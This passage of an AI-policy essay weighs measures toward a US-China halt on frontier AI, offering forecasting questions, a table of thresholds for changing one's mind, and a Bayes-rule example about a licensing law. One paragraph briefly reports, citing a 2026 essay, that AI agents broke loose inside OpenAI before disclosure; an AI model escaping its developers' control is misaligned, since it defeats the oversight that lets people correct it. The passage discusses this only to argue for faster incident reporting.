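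The value of a halt also depends on how long it lasts. Under Zvi's introduction to Plan A, a commenter who is apparently one of the plan's authors estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. That is much lower than the 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or degrades, so work on keeping an agreement together may be worth more than work on finding the last hidden chips.

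Forecasts of a treaty estimate the chance of a halt, but not how much a measure would change that chance. To estimate the change, forecasters would need to answer a pair of questions, such as whether the United States and China will agree to a verified halt by 2032 if Congress passes a licensing law in 2027, and whether they will if it doesn't. The difference between the answers could still mislead, because Congress is more likely to pass the law after a frightening accident, which would also make a halt more likely. Asking only about a bill that narrowly passes or narrowly fails would reduce this problem.

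### What should change someone's mind

Supporters and opponents could write down in advance what would make them switch. These thresholds are suggestions, to be checked within two years of adoption:

| Measure | A supporter should withdraw if | An opponent should give support if |
|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | More than half of the chips meant for US sites end up abroad, or Chinese models draw level and Beijing has offered nothing | Less than a fifth end up abroad, and China accepts inspections or a limit of its own |
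| US licensing | The agency has never stopped or changed a training run, or can't inspect chips | The agency finds a danger that a company missed or hid, and little frontier work has moved abroad |
| US-China cap | Either government blocks an inspection, or algorithms outpace the schedule and the two can't agree on a lower cap | Both have passed surprise inspections and lowered the cap at least once |

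No single sign is conclusive. Suppose Ruth's +1 for licensing comes from a 70% chance that the law is a stepping stone, which would raise the chance of a halt by 4 points, and a 30% chance that it is a substitute, which would lower it by 6. After two years, the agency has refused no applications. She thinks the chance of this is 80% if the law is a substitute and 30% if it is a stepping stone, since refusals can be rare for innocent reasons. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the law is a substitute rises to 53%, and her total falls from 1.9 to about 1.0. A second, independent sign of the same strength would lower her total to about 0.1, and a third would make it negative.

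Speed of reporting would be a good second sign. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay published a year after the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the company disclosed it. Under a working licensing law, the agency should hear of such an escape within days. The law would have to define a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

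Some tests can come before a measure is adopted. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking whether a politician who proposes a data center ban has a vision of where it all ends up. Before adopting the cap, each government could try to find its own chips. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where its country's chips are, in which case it couldn't prove it was complying even if it wanted a deal.

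Two years without a catastrophe shouldn't change anyone's mind, because Omar thinks a catastrophe is unlikely in any case, and Ruth expects it from systems that companies may not have built by then.
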